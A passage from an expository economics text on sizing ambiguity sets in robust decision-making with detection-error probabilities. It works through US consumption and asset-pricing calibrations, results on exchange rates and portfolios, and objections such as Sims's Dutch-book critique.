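The permitted shift is $2z$ standard errors of the average shock, whatever the sample length $T$. Changing $T$ affects the size of the feared loss, but how unusual the worst-case mean would look to a statistician depends only on $p$.

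The factor of 2 is easy to overlook. It arises because the test's cut-off lies halfway between the two means. An error rate of 10 per cent admits a model at the edge of a 99 per cent confidence interval around the reference mean, so it is not equivalent to a significance level of 10 per cent. An error rate of 5 per cent admits a model at the edge of a 99.9 per cent interval. To stay within two standard errors, a modeller needs a $p$ of about 0.16 or more. QuantEcon states that for error rates between 5 and 20 per cent, worst-case growth stays inside a two-standard-error band or very near it. The lecture's own formula supports this at 20 per cent, but at 5 per cent it gives a distance of 3.29 standard errors.

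If the modeller estimated the reference mean from the same $T$ observations, the average surprise in that sample is zero by construction, and the log likelihood ratio of the worst case to the reference model is exactly $-\tfrac12w^2T$, or $-2z^2$. The likelihood ratio in favour of the reference model is therefore about 4 to 1 at an error rate of 0.20, 27 to 1 at 0.10, and above 220 to 1 at 0.05. These ratios are compatible with the error rates because $p$ is an average over all the samples that the two models could produce, including many in which the average surprise falls near the midpoint. The actual sample cannot be one of these because the modeller centred the reference model on it. The rule therefore admits models that might be hard to distinguish from the reference model in a fresh sample of the same length, even if the existing sample is already strong evidence against them.

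### Error rates in use

Economists who use the method have chosen error rates in a fairly narrow range. Hansen and Sargent accepted 25 per cent for Ball's model, and Dennis and colleagues chose 20 per cent for theirs. QuantEcon uses 10 per cent for 235 quarters of data and calls that level conservative. Anderson and colleagues described alternatives with error rates somewhat above 8 per cent as hard to detect, and those with a rate of 0.2 per cent as easy to detect.

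The usual reason for accepting an error rate is that a statistician would still choose the wrong model fairly often at that rate. This reason concerns the strength of the evidence and ignores how much a mistake would harm the decision maker. Barillas and colleagues wanted to judge the evidence because the alternative was to set the same parameter from experiments on risk aversion. People's attitudes to gambles with known odds are a poor guide to how much they doubt a model of economic growth.

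Whether an error rate of 0.10 is conservative depends on the comparison. The number is familiar in statistics, but a conventional test would reject the worst case it permits at about the 1 per cent level. An error rate of 0.20 is closer to ordinary practice, because it puts the worst case 1.68 standard errors away, very near the cutoff for a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level. A modeller can still defend 0.10 by arguing that overlooking a harmful model is worse than fearing a harmless one, but should make that argument openly, because 0.10 looks like a stricter limit on the worst case than it is. The separate objection that any such choice is arbitrary is discussed with the other objections to the method.

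### Which observations count

In the consumption studies, $T$ is 235 because the American series runs from 1948 to 2006, which gives 235 quarterly growth rates. Some studies of the stock market use annual data from 1891 to 1994, which cover 104 years instead of 59 and would reduce the permitted annual shift by a quarter. Counting all 104 years is justified only if the same process generated growth before the First World War and after the Second. If it did not, the early years provide little information about the present, and counting them makes the decision maker too confident.

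The shift must also be computed in the same unit of time as the shocks to which it is applied. At an error rate of 0.10, a shift of 0.167 standard deviations a quarter over 235 quarters is the same loss of growth as 0.097 a month over 705 months, or 0.334 a year over 58¾ years, because drift accumulates in proportion to time and noise in proportion to its square root. Switching to monthly data triples $T$ without adding information about average growth. Computing the shift from 705 months and applying it to quarterly shocks would reduce the household's caution by more than 40 per cent. Anderson and colleagues note this scaling when they choose 200 quarters over 600 months.

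Even with the dates fixed, researchers must choose which data series to use. QuantEcon rebuilt consumption for the same 235 quarters from current public data and found average growth of 0.550 per cent a quarter, where Barillas and colleagues had 0.495. The difference of 0.055 percentage points is as large as the entire shift that an error rate of 0.20 permits. The rebuilt series shows higher growth, while the household fears lower growth, but a difference this large still suggests that fearing a shift of the same size is not excessive.

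Balter and Pelsser (2015), in *Quantifying Ambiguity Bounds Through Hypothetical Statistical Testing*, argue that $T$ should be the number of years ahead over which the decision maker expects no structural break, not the number of past observations. The test is hypothetical and would be run at the end of those years. They reject counting past observations because the modeller has already used them to build the reference model, and would be relying on the same limited record twice. They also want protection against changes that history has not revealed.

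The odds of 27 to 1 justify their worry about using the data twice. But under their remedy, an investor who expects a century without a break has small doubts today, even though the observations that would expose a bad model have not yet arrived. The remedy also replaces a number that anyone can count with one that the decision maker has to guess. The length of the past record, minus any years that no longer resemble the present, seems to better describe what a person could know when making the decision.

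### A limit from two error rates

Balter and Pelsser also replace the single error rate with two. Their test wrongly rejects the reference model with probability α, and it misses a true alternative with probability β. An alternative belongs to the set if the test would detect it with a probability of no more than $1-\beta$. If $z_\alpha$ and $z_\beta$ are the normal values exceeded with those probabilities, the largest permitted shift is

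$$k=\frac{z_\alpha+z_\beta}{\sqrt T}.$$

With the customary α of 5 per cent and β of 20 per cent, the limit is $2.48/\sqrt T$. Setting both rates equal to $p$ gives $2z/\sqrt T$ again, and the customary pair is equivalent to a $p$ of about 0.107. A β of 50 per cent gives the ordinary one-sided confidence limit. Separate rates are useful when one mistake does more harm than the other. Anderson and colleagues concede that their test, which treats the mistakes alike and compares only two models, is in some ways too simple.

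The two methods also apply their limits differently over time. Hansen and Sargent limit the discounted total of relative entropy, which is why some models within their limit are easier to detect than the worst case. Balter and Pelsser cap the size of the shift at $k$ at every instant, but let the shift depend on time and past events. They prove that no model under this cap is easier to detect than a constant shift of size $k$. This follows because the test becomes more powerful as the likelihood ratio becomes more variable, and the ratio varies most when the shift is always at the cap.

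Such a set includes changes in the spread of outcomes as well as in average growth. In one of their examples, the alternative pushes a random walk upwards whenever it is above its starting point and downwards whenever it is below. This widens the range of likely final positions without changing the expected one, and reversing the pushes narrows the range. Because the cap does not depend on any decision, the modeller can fix the set before stating the problem, whereas Hansen and Sargent's procedure requires the payoffs first.

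Balter and Pelsser convert the cap on the shift into a limit on relative entropy over the whole sample, $\tfrac12k^2T$, which is 3.08 at their customary rates, and mistakenly treat the two limits as defining the same set. Suppose that the reference model gives some event a 4.6 per cent chance. Conditioning the model on that event produces an alternative with relative entropy $-\log 0.046$, or 3.08, which just meets the limit. A test that rejects the reference model whenever the event occurs will falsely reject it less than 5 per cent of the time and always detect the alternative. The guarantee therefore holds for the cap on the shift but not for the entropy limit.

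Their investment example shows how much can depend on $T$. Shares return an average of 8 per cent a year with a volatility of 16 per cent, the safe asset returns 4 per cent, and the investor has a risk aversion of 1. An investor without doubts would borrow to put 156 per cent of wealth in shares. An investor who has doubts subtracts $k$ times the volatility from the 4-point premium. When $T$ is 200 years, this investor puts 46.7 per cent of wealth in shares. When $T$ is 100 years, the deduction is 3.97 points and the holding falls to 1.25 per cent. With the 59 years of postwar data, the deduction exceeds the premium, so the investor holds no shares.

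The formula also makes older calibrations easier to compare. In 2004, Pascal Maenhout used a portfolio model to explain the high return on shares by a risk aversion of 7 and an uncertainty aversion of 14. The second number has no obvious meaning, but Balter and Pelsser find that it corresponds to a false-rejection rate of 5 per cent and a detection rate of 73 per cent over 100 years. This is equivalent to a single error rate $p$ of about 0.13, well within the range that other economists accept.

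### Confidence regions

In operations research the same problem is called distributionally robust optimisation. The reference model is usually a distribution estimated from independent observations, and a common way to size the set is to make it a confidence region. According to Balter and Pelsser, Aharon Ben-Tal and colleagues did this in 2013 by working out how far an estimated distribution tends to be from the true one and setting the radius at a chosen quantile of that distance.

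With $m$ possible outcomes and a large sample of $n$ observations, $2n$ times the relative entropy between the estimated and the true distribution approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom. The ferry example has two outcomes, so the 95 per cent point is 3.84. If 60 of 100 arrivals were punctual, the radius is $3.84/200$, and the set includes probabilities of punctuality from about 50 to 70 per cent. The detection-error limit of 10 per cent let this probability fall to 47 per cent, but it leads to the same choices.

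If the observations are independent and the process stays the same, a 95 per cent confidence region contains the true distribution in about 95 per cent of samples. The detection method provides no such guarantee. However, the region has to allow for errors in every direction at once, so it widens as the number of outcomes grows. With ten outcomes, the 95 per cent point of the chi-squared distribution is 16.9. The worst case can then move the one average that matters to the decision by 4.1 standard errors, which is further than a detection-error limit of 5 per cent would allow.

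Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, object that modellers choose confidence levels of 90, 95 or 99 per cent without looking at the data or the objective. They see no reason for those levels to lead to good decisions. In their portfolio example, the usual levels gave solutions at the very cautious end of the range.

### Tuning by performance on new data

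Gotoh and colleagues judge the amount of caution by its results. They use the penalty form of the problem, and for relative entropy a little robustness is nearly the same as subtracting a multiple of the payoff's variance:

$$-\theta\log E[\exp(-V/\theta)]\ \approx\ E[V]-\frac{\operatorname{Var}(V)}{2\theta}.$$

The modeller estimates how each value of θ would affect the mean and variance of the payoff on new data with the bootstrap, which draws artificial samples from the actual record with replacement. The modeller then chooses a point on the resulting curve of means and variances.

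In one test, Gotoh and colleagues fitted a model of breast-cancer diagnosis to 569 cases. A moderate amount of robustness improved the average fit on new data by 1.1 per cent and reduced its variance by about a third. In the other test, an investor chose among ten assets using 50 monthly returns. Every amount of robustness lowered the investor's expected utility, so a modeller who looked only at the average would have chosen none. But one setting reduced the variance by 42 per cent while lowering expected utility by 0.07 per cent. Gotoh and colleagues prove that the variance falls by almost an order of magnitude more than the mean changes when payoffs are concave, samples are large and the amount of robustness is small.

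This approach shows decision makers how much average payoff they lose by being cautious, which neither $p$ nor a confidence level does. But the modeller still has to decide how much of it to give up for a lower variance. The artificial samples also come from the actual record, so they can reveal sensitivity to chance but not dangers missing from the data. Gotoh and colleagues also describe a method that starts from a target payoff and finds the most robust decision that still reaches it in the worst case. This suits an organisation with a fixed obligation, such as a pension fund, but the size of the set then depends on the organisation's needs rather than its reasons for doubting the model.

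### Events outside the reference model

Relative entropy has a blind spot. If an alternative gives any chance to an event that the reference model rules out, its relative entropy is infinite, so no finite limit admits it. The data may nevertheless be unable to expose it. Suppose that such an event has a probability of ε in each quarter, and the alternative otherwise agrees with the reference model. A statistician chooses the wrong model only if the alternative is true and the event never happens, so

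$$p=\tfrac12(1-\varepsilon)^T.$$

With 235 quarters of data and a chance of 0.5 per cent a quarter, the error rate is 15 per cent. This alternative is reasonable to fear by the detection standard, but the entropy limit excludes it.

Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, build sets that do contain such alternatives. Each is a *credal set*, a closed convex set of probability distributions for use where no single distribution is justified. Its members are mixtures that give weight $1-\varepsilon$ to the reference distribution and weight $\varepsilon$ to an arbitrary distribution. If losses are unbounded, the arbitrary part makes the worst-case expected loss infinite. Chen and colleagues therefore use the data to find a bounded region that contains most of the true distribution, and confine the arbitrary part to that region. The worst-case expected loss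 is then $1-\varepsilon$ times the average loss in the region plus $\varepsilon$ times the largest loss in it, and they bound the contribution from outside the region separately.

Chen and colleagues reserve part of the data to certify how much probability the region contains. With 1,000 reserved observations and 95 per cent confidence, the method can certify at most about 95.7 per cent. The observations must be independent draws from one distribution. The certificate does not determine ε, the share of arbitrary contamination, which they select by validation. Their choice of which outcomes to consider is therefore better supported than their choice of how much weight to give them.

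### Named worries, surveys and forecast tests

A decision maker with a specific worry can add a model of it directly to the ambiguity set. Hansen and Sargent (2016), in *Sets of Models and Prices of Uncertainty*, start from a reference model and a family of named alternatives, then add models that are statistically close to either. An investor might name an alternative in which slow consumption growth lasts longer than the reference model implies. The investor has to know what to worry about and still has to measure closeness, but no longer has to treat all small departures from the reference model alike.

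Surveys offer evidence on how fearful people are. Bhandari, Borovička and Ho use them in *Identifying ambiguity shocks in business cycle models using survey data*. If households act on a worst-case model and their answers reflect it, the gap between their forecasts and those of a reference model measures the distortion. Both conditions are doubtful, since a gloomy forecast may also come from inattention or a mistake. Even a perfect measurement of people's caution would not show that it is justified. Detection-error probabilities can help assess whether it is. For example, if households expect growth to be four standard errors below the reference mean, the implied $p$ is about 2 per cent, and few economists would call that a reasonable doubt.

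*Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control* (Preciado, 2026) studies controllers that plan from forecasts of demand, disturbances or the behaviour of others. It proposes setting the size of the ambiguity set from tests of the forecaster. The tests weight each forecast error by its effect on the value of the chosen plan, because errors that cancel in a plain average may not cancel once weighted. The set contains the average outcomes compatible with the test results, so a further informative test makes it smaller. In one simulated study, adding two well-chosen tests reduced the largest possible error in the plan's estimated value by at least 80.8 per cent.

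Preciado's guarantee covers changes in how often each situation arises, within a range declared in advance, but not changes in what happens in a given situation. It limits the error in the plan's estimated value without showing that the plan is close to the best one. It also needs many independent episodes. In another simulation, Preciado used 100,000 new episodes to certify two corrected forecasters at a set tolerance, while the uncorrected one failed at every setting. An engineer who can rerun a system may be able to collect that many, but a central bank has only one history of its economy. A rule based on the length of a single record remains more practical for decision makers in that position.

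## A full calibration on US consumption data, and results elsewhere

The best-known use of detection-error probabilities concerns the return on shares. Barillas and colleagues started from a model that fits this return only if investors are enormously averse to risk, and asked how much of that aversion could instead be doubt about the model. Their worst case is a constant shift in the mean, so a reader can check each step with a pocket calculator.

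### The reward for holding shares

In the postwar American data, shares returned an average of 2.27 per cent a quarter and a nearly riskless bond returned 0.32 per cent. The quarterly difference averaged 1.95 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 7.67 points. Investors therefore earned about 0.25 points of extra return for each point of volatility.

To judge whether 0.25 is a lot, economists use a *stochastic discount factor* $m$, which weights each future payoff by how much the household will value extra consumption when the payoff arrives. The price of a payoff $y$ is $E[my]$. Someone who borrows at the safe rate to buy shares pays nothing today, so the excess return $\xi$ must satisfy $E[m\xi]=0$. This expectation equals $E[m]E[\xi]$ plus the covariance of $m$ and $\xi$, and a covariance cannot be larger in size than the product of the two standard deviations. It follows that

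$$\frac{E[\xi]}{\sigma(\xi)}\ \le\ \frac{\sigma(m)}{E[m]}.$$

Lars Hansen and Ravi Jagannathan published this bound in 1991. Its right-hand side is the *market price of risk*, the largest reward per unit of volatility that any asset can offer.

In the model of asset prices that Robert Lucas proposed in 1978, the market price of risk is roughly $\gamma\sigma$, where γ is the household's risk aversion and σ is the standard deviation of consumption growth. Since σ is only 0.5 per cent a quarter, a market price of risk of 0.25 requires a γ of about 50. In this model, a household that strongly dislikes risk also strongly dislikes consuming less now than later, so it would want to borrow heavily against its future income unless the interest rate were about 25 per cent a quarter.

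In 2000 Thomas Tallarini removed most of the second difficulty by using preferences that separate a household's attitude to risk from its willingness to shift consumption over time. With a γ of 50, these preferences still give a price of risk of 0.25, but the interest rate falls to about 0.9 per cent a quarter.

Lucas objected in 2003, as QuantEcon recounts, that nobody had found a risk aversion of 50 or 100 in the way people insure themselves, choose portfolios or play lotteries. A household with a γ of 50 would give up 8.7 per cent of its consumption to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing 10 per cent. With logarithmic utility (a γ of 1), it would give up 0.5 per cent.

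### Turning an error rate into a price

Barillas, Hansen and Sargent give their household logarithmic utility and a doubt about its model of consumption growth. This household ranks consumption plans exactly as Tallarini's does when

$$\gamma=1+\frac{1}{(1-\beta)\,\theta}.$$

Asset prices therefore cannot show which of the two households is the real one. But the parameter now measures doubt, so a modeller can set it from an error rate. With β at 0.995, σ at 0.005 and an error rate of 10 per cent, the calculation has four steps:

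1. With 235 quarters of data, the permitted mean shift is $-2\times1.28/\sqrt{235}$, or −0.167.
2. The penalty that produces this shift is $\theta=0.005/(0.005\times0.167)$, or 5.98.
3. The equivalent risk aversion is $1+1/(0.005\times5.98)$, or 34.
4. A shock ε changes the logarithm of the discount factor by $-(\sigma+|w|)\,\varepsilon$, so the market price of risk is $\sqrt{\exp((\sigma+|w|)^2)-1}$, or 0.173.

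When $\sigma$ and $|w|$ are small, the last formula is approximately $\sigma+|w|$. Logarithmic utility contributes the $\sigma$ term, which is only 0.005. The rest is the *market price of model uncertainty*, the extra expected return per unit of volatility that investors demand because they doubt their model. This price is almost equal to the mean shift, which depends only on $p$ and $T$, so $p$ and $T$ also determine the price, regardless of the household's patience or the average growth of consumption.

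| Error rate $p$ | Mean shift, absolute value | Equivalent risk aversion | Market price of risk | Share of the observed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.110 | 23 | 0.115 | 45% |
| 0.10 | 0.167 | 34 | 0.173 | 68% |
| 0.05 | 0.215 | 44 | 0.222 | 87% |
| 0.03 | 0.245 | 50 | 0.254 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.304 | 62 | 0.316 | 124% |

At a detection-error probability of 10 per cent, doubt about the model accounts for about two thirds of what investors earned. The worst case they fear lowers consumption growth only modestly, from 1.98 per cent a year under the reference model to 1.65 per cent.

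The model accounts for the whole reward only if the error rate falls to 3 per cent, which puts the worst-case growth rate 3.8 standard errors below the estimate. As Barillas and colleagues say, plausible error rates bring the price of uncertainty close to the Hansen–Jagannathan bound, but they do not bring it all the way. The last third of the reward requires investors to fear a growth rate that most econometricians would dismiss after looking at the data. An investor who trusted only the most recent 109 quarters could demand the full reward at an error rate of 10 per cent, but would need a reason to ignore the other half of the record.

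The comparison with actual returns also assumes that the reference model is true. In that case the investor's doubts exist only "in his head", as Anderson and colleagues put it, and he earns the price of uncertainty because growth keeps turning out faster than he feared. If consumption had followed the worst-case model, the average reward per unit of volatility would have been about 0.005.

The model fits the riskless interest rate less well. At a detection-error probability of 3 per cent, it implies a rate of 0.88 per cent a quarter, compared with an actual average of 0.32. This gap matters for the full Hansen–Jagannathan bound, which rises from 0.25 to about 0.93 at the model's interest rate. The rise is large because a nearly riskless bond returns 0.56 percentage points too little, with a standard deviation of only 0.61 points, so selling it would earn a very large reward for the risk.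 QuantEcon judges success by the lowest point of the bound, which is the reward on shares alone.

The other gap is that the market price of risk does not explain why share returns have a standard deviation of 7.7 per cent a quarter. It is what an asset earns per unit of volatility if its return moves in step with consumption. In this model, the return on a claim to all future consumption is only as volatile as consumption growth, which has a standard deviation of 0.5 per cent a quarter.

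### The same doubts about a different economy

Tallarini also studied trend-stationary consumption, where shocks fade and a given θ produces only a fifth of the mean shift.

| | Random walk | Trend-stationary, same θ | Trend-stationary, same $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty θ | 5.98 | 5.98 | 1.20 |
| Error rate $p$ | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Equivalent risk aversion | 34 | 34 | 168 |
| Market price of risk | 0.173 | 0.039 | 0.173 |

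If the modeller holds θ fixed, the household's worst-case model moves so close to its reference model that a test between them would pick the wrong one 40 per cent of the time, and the price of risk falls by more than three quarters. Holding $p$ fixed instead leaves the price of risk unchanged to three decimal places.

The QuantEcon lecture states that matching the observed price of risk requires a risk aversion of about 75 when consumption is trend-stationary. The lecture's own formulas give about 245, and at 75 they produce a price of risk of only 0.08. Okubo calculated an error rate of 2.8 per cent for this case, which supports the larger figure because it corresponds to a risk aversion of about 250.

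The difference between 50 and 245 is hard to reconcile with the view that γ is a taste. The household and the asset prices are the same in both cases, and only the economist's description of consumption has changed, yet the household's apparent dislike of risk has increased fivefold. The detection-error probability $p$ does not jump in this way, because matching the reward requires an error rate of about 3 per cent under either description. Fixing $p$ also fixes the size of the ambiguity set. At an error rate of 10 per cent, the limit on discounted relative entropy is 2.78 in both models.

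A modeller who takes this view must recalculate θ whenever the environment changes, whereas someone who believes in a fixed taste for risk would keep γ unchanged. The two approaches agree about any single economy but make different predictions about what happens when it changes. If the volatility of consumption growth fell by half in the random-walk model, the market price of risk would also fall by half, to 0.086, with γ fixed at 34. With $p$ fixed at 10 per cent, it would fall only from 0.173 to 0.171, because the household still could not measure average growth to within a sixth of a standard deviation. A long enough record of returns before and after such a change could in principle distinguish the two views, provided the modeller's choice of $p$ and $T$ did not change.

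### Why prices and detection move together

Anderson and colleagues show that the same shift appears in asset pricing and error detection for a very broad class of economies, so the agreement between the two consumption models is not a coincidence of their parameters. In their continuous-time setting, a common way to price an asset is to alter the drift of the state $x$ pessimistically, calculate the expected payoff under the altered process, and discount it at the riskless rate. When the household trusts its model, the required change in drift is $\Lambda(x)\,r(x)$, where $\Lambda(x)$ is again the matrix that carries random disturbances into the state and $r(x)$ reflects how marginal utility responds to each disturbance. In most models with reasonable risk aversion, $r(x)$ is much too small to match actual returns.

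A household that doubts its model makes plans as if the drift contained the additional term $\Lambda(x)\,w(x)$. Asset prices then reflect a total adjustment of $\Lambda(x)\,[r(x)+w(x)]$. The reference model and the worst case differ only in $w(x)$, so a statistician needs only $w(x)$ to compare them. Evidence for telling them apart accumulates at a rate of at most $|w(x)|^2/8$ per period. When the price of uncertainty is high, the worst case can therefore be detected quickly, regardless of what the household consumes or owns.

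This gives a useful ceiling. Suppose that doubts contribute a steady 0.245 per quarter to the price of risk in some economy with continuous disturbances. The Chernoff bound then limits the error rate with 235 quarters of data to

$$p\le\tfrac12\exp\!\Big(-\frac{235\times0.245^2}{8}\Big)\approx 0.085 .$$

No choice of income process or preferences can raise the error rate further. A modeller who wants doubts to explain the entire reward on shares and an error rate of 10 or 20 per cent must use a shorter record or let the price vary over time. The exact error rate for a constant shift is even lower, at 3 per cent.

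The link is less direct outside this setting. If the state can also jump, the distortion of jump frequencies enters both asset prices and the detection bound alongside $w(x)$. The bound may also be a poor guide to the actual error rate when the shift varies a lot. Anderson and colleagues claim a tight link only to the extent that the bound is informative about that rate.

### What the household would pay to lose its doubts

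Barillas and colleagues argue that the large reward investors demand for bearing risk does not show that people would gain much from a smoother economy. Most of that reward compensates for doubt, which a policy that smooths consumption does not remove. Economists have often used asset prices to estimate this gain, reasoning that investors who demand a large reward for bearing risk would pay a lot to be rid of it.

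They compare the random walk with a perfectly certain consumption path that has the same average level, and calculate how far the certain path's starting point could drop before the household preferred the random walk. With logarithmic utility and no doubts, the drop is $\beta\sigma^2/(2(1-\beta))$ in logs, or 0.25 per cent. Lucas's own estimate was even smaller, about 0.05 per cent.

For the household with an error rate of 10 per cent, the drop in initial log consumption is 0.086, and doubts account for 97 per cent of it. QuantEcon converts the whole drop to 8.9 per cent of consumption, using the lower starting level as the base. As a share of the household's initial consumption before the drop, it is 8.2 per cent.

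The size of the sacrifice depends on whether the household faces a penalty or a hard limit on departures from its model. The figure of 8.9 per cent is for a penalty. With a hard limit and the same feared worst case, the part due to doubt doubles, and the total is 18 per cent by the same conversion. The household would pay the same prices for shares and bonds in both cases.

The assumed behaviour of consumption matters even more. Barillas and colleagues state that a fixed error rate gives virtually identical costs of model uncertainty and asset prices in the random-walk and trend-stationary models. Under QuantEcon's formulas, the prices are virtually identical but the costs are not. At an error rate of 10 per cent, the part of the sacrifice that comes from doubt is 8.7 per cent for the random walk and 1.7 per cent for the trend-stationary model. The costs differ because a small loss of growth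 accumulates for ever in a random walk, leaving expected log consumption 0.20 below the reference path after 60 years. In the trend-stationary model, the same quarterly shift lowers consumption by only 0.04 over that period, and the gap then hardly widens.

A detection-error probability can therefore determine the premium investors demand for their doubts while leaving the harm they fear almost undetermined. That harm is also unusual, because consumption in this economy does not depend on the household's decisions and would stay the same if the household lost its doubts. The household would gain only by valuing its prospects more highly.

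### Stock and currency prices

Doubt about growth does not explain the volatility of share prices. In *Robustifying Shiller*, a 2006 draft, Lewis and Whiteman ask whether a different doubt could. They start from Robert Shiller's 1981 observation that if a share price is the best forecast of discounted future dividends, it should vary less than those discounted dividends do. In detrended American data from 1871 to 1979, the standard deviation was 42.7 for prices and 7.2 for the discounted value of the dividends that companies later paid.

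Lewis and Whiteman replace the best forecast with a robust one. An investor who fears that the dividend model is wrong reacts more strongly to news, because misjudging a lasting change causes large losses. When the investor guards against the largest possible misspecification, the predicted standard deviation of prices is 89.5, more than twice the actual figure. Lewis and Whiteman concede that the misspecification this investor fears is extremely unlikely.

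They then increase the penalty on misspecification until the predicted volatility matches the data. But by their own formula, the investor is then guarding against dividends with about 17 times the variance that the reference model implies. The problem is probably worse than that, because the calculation assumes that dividend shocks have a standard deviation of 1. Dividends as persistent and variable as those they report would have shocks with a standard deviation of only about 0.35. With shocks that small, even the most cautious forecast gives prices a standard deviation of about 32, which is too low.

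A richer, joint model of dividends and prices gave a result more favourable to robustness. Adding one parameter for robustness raised the log likelihood from −589.6 to −577.8. An unrestricted model with ten more parameters reached −569.3, too small an improvement to reject the robust model at the 5 per cent level. But a good fit shows only that investors behave as if they had these fears, and the draft does not calculate how easily data would dispel them.

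*Robustness and Exchange Rate Volatility*, by Djeutem and Kasa, reports that a 2008 version found the required error rates implausibly small if the statistician saw only dividends, but reasonable if the statistician saw both dividends and prices. An extra series cannot make the best test between two given models less accurate, so the higher error rates must come from comparing different models. They do not make the fears that the dividend record had already ruled out any more plausible.

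Djeutem and Kasa study six exchange rates against the dollar from 1973 to 2011. In their model, the value of a currency is a forecast of economic fundamentals, here relative money supplies and incomes. Actual exchange rates vary far more than such a forecast should. As with shares, the most cautious forecasts are too volatile. They therefore pick the penalty that reproduces the volatility of each currency relative to its fundamentals, and calculate $p$ from the fundamentals alone. With 150 quarters of data, they report error rates from 7.5 per cent for the Swiss franc to 13.1 per cent for the pound. They repeat the calculation with 100 quarters, because traders in the 1980s did not have data from the 2000s, and get 9.9 to 15.1 per cent. They conclude that a plausible amount of doubt explains the volatility.

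These error rates cannot be right. At the penalties that Djeutem and Kasa report, a shock to fundamentals has an immediate effect between 13 and 31 times as large in the worst-case model as in the reference model. Five quarters of data would usually reveal a change that large. The error rates are also in the wrong order, since the franc has the lowest rate despite having the smallest distortion, and the pound has the highest despite having the largest. Djeutem and Kasa correctly define the standard error of the test as an integral, but a slip in the algebra makes their solution for it too large by a factor of about 13 to 31. With the correct value, $p$ is practically zero for all six currencies.

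On the evidence of fundamentals alone, then, detection-error probabilities count against robustness as an explanation of volatility in both markets.

### Portfolios, bonds and monetary policy

Pascal Maenhout reached a similar but milder conclusion for portfolio choice. In his 2004 model, share returns were independent from one period to the next. In 2006 he let the expected reward on shares rise and fall around a long-run average. This made the worst case easier to tell apart from the reference model, so an investor could justify less caution and robustness affected the portfolio less. The investor still held fewer shares than one without doubts about the model, but a larger proportion of the holding served as a hedge against changes in the expected reward.

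The test does not always reduce caution. Kleshchelskiy and Vincent (2007), in *Robust Equilibrium Yield Curves*, combine robustness with output growth whose volatility changes over time. Doubts amplify the effect of these changes on asset prices, and the price of model uncertainty varies with the state of the economy. They find that the models their investor fears are statistically hard to distinguish from one another. Small doubts therefore affect prices more when volatility varies than in the random-walk model of Barillas, Hansen and Sargent, where the price of uncertainty is constant.

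Economists studying monetary policy have used smaller fears of misspecification than in the consumption example, where the mean shift was 0.167. Hansen and Sargent's error rate for Ball's model corresponds to a constant shift of 0.11 standard deviations per period, and Dennis, Leitemo and Söderström's corresponds to 0.12. Fears of that size still raised the loss by 49 per cent for one of the two central banks that Dennis and his co-authors compared, but by only 2.1 per cent for the other.

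## Objections to the calibrated set and the replies

In the consumption example, a household with 235 quarters of data and an error rate of 10 per cent plans as if consumption will grow by 1.65 per cent a year, although its best estimate is 1.98 per cent. A critic can ask why the household should act on the lower figure just because the data do not firmly rule it out.

### Planning for a model that is only possible

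A Bayesian would give each growth rate a weight and average over them. Suppose the Bayesian starts with equal weights. The record favours the higher rate by about 27 to 1, which leaves a weight of 3.6 per cent on the lower rate. This reduces expected growth by about 0.01 percentage points a year, compared with 0.33 points for the robust household.

Anderson and colleagues reply by describing an artificial Bayesian who fully believes the worst-case model and makes the same choices as the robust planner. If the reference model is true, this Bayesian's beliefs are false, but the calibration keeps them close enough to the truth that it would be hard to tell they are false from the available data. Sargent makes a similar point in an interview reproduced by the blogger himaginary (2012). Asked whether his theory can be recast in Bayesian terms, he answers that it depends on one's perspective, but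 that one can find a suitable prior after the fact.

With normal shocks, a Bayesian's estimate of growth is a weighted average of the prior mean and the average in the data, so we can work out what that prior would have to be. A Bayesian whose prior counted for as much as the whole postwar record must have started at about 1.31 per cent to arrive at 1.65 per cent. If the prior counted for half as much as the record, the starting point must have been about 0.98 per cent. Someone who thought the postwar decades were unusually lucky might hold such a prior, but it is a strong opinion and needs a justification other than the low power of a test.

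The artificial Bayesian also has to change beliefs whenever the decision changes. In the ferry example, a bet and its mirror image have opposite worst cases, but an ordinary Bayesian would use the same probability to judge both.

In some problems no such Bayesian exists. In *Four types of ignorance*, a comment on a paper by Hansen and Sargent, Uhlig (2015) explains that a maxmin problem has a Bayesian reading if the answer stays the same when one fixes the worst model first and then chooses the best action for it. This is often true in smooth problems, but not for the hiker lost in the forest. Barlevy notes that no probability distribution over the road's position makes the path with the shortest guaranteed length also the shortest on average.

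The reply therefore shows that a robust choice is compatible with beliefs that the data would not easily reject, but not that the decision maker should prefer those beliefs to a weighted average.

### Paying to end up worse off

Christopher Sims argued in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001) that nobody should advise policymakers to violate the *sure-thing principle*, as the maxmin rule does. Under this principle, someone who would prefer one action to another whether or not an event occurs should also prefer it before finding out. Sims added that making a new maxmin choice at each step can lead a person into a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

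In one example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Ticket A pays 100 dollars if a ball drawn from the urn is red or yellow, and ticket B pays 100 dollars if it is black or yellow. A player who admits every possible mixture values A at its worst expected payoff, about 33 dollars, and B at about 67 dollars, its expected payoff under every mixture. Such a player who owns A will therefore pay a dollar to exchange it for B.

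Someone then draws a ball and announces whether it is yellow. If it is, both tickets win and the player has wasted a dollar. If it is not, the player revises every model in the set. The chance of red is now at least a third, while the chance of black could be zero, so the player pays another dollar to exchange B for A. The player would have done better to keep A from the beginning, whatever the ball's colour.

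Calibration shrinks the ambiguity set and so reduces what an exploiter could take, but some loss remains possible as long as the set contains more than one mixture. If the player is sure that the urn holds between 20 and 40 black balls, the most the player would pay is 11 dollars for the first exchange, down from 33, and 3 dollars for the second.

Barlevy replies that the choice of principle is a matter of taste. He cites Menahem Yaari's finding that people who maximise expected utility are open to other kinds of Dutch books, and adds that nobody could fault a policymaker who understood the danger and kept to the original decision. This defence works better for private individuals than for officials who spend other people's money. Sims held central banks to a stricter standard than a consumer buying a washing machine.

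Hansen and Sargent's penalty problem allows a better reply. With θ fixed, the planner ranks actions by $-\theta\log E[\exp(-V/\theta)]$, where $E$ is the expectation under the reference model. This gives the same ranking as $E[-\exp(-V/\theta)]$, which is an ordinary expected utility with extra risk aversion, so it satisfies the sure-thing principle. A planner whose reference model gives all three colours equal chances would be indifferent between A and B, before and after the announcement, and would pay for neither exchange.

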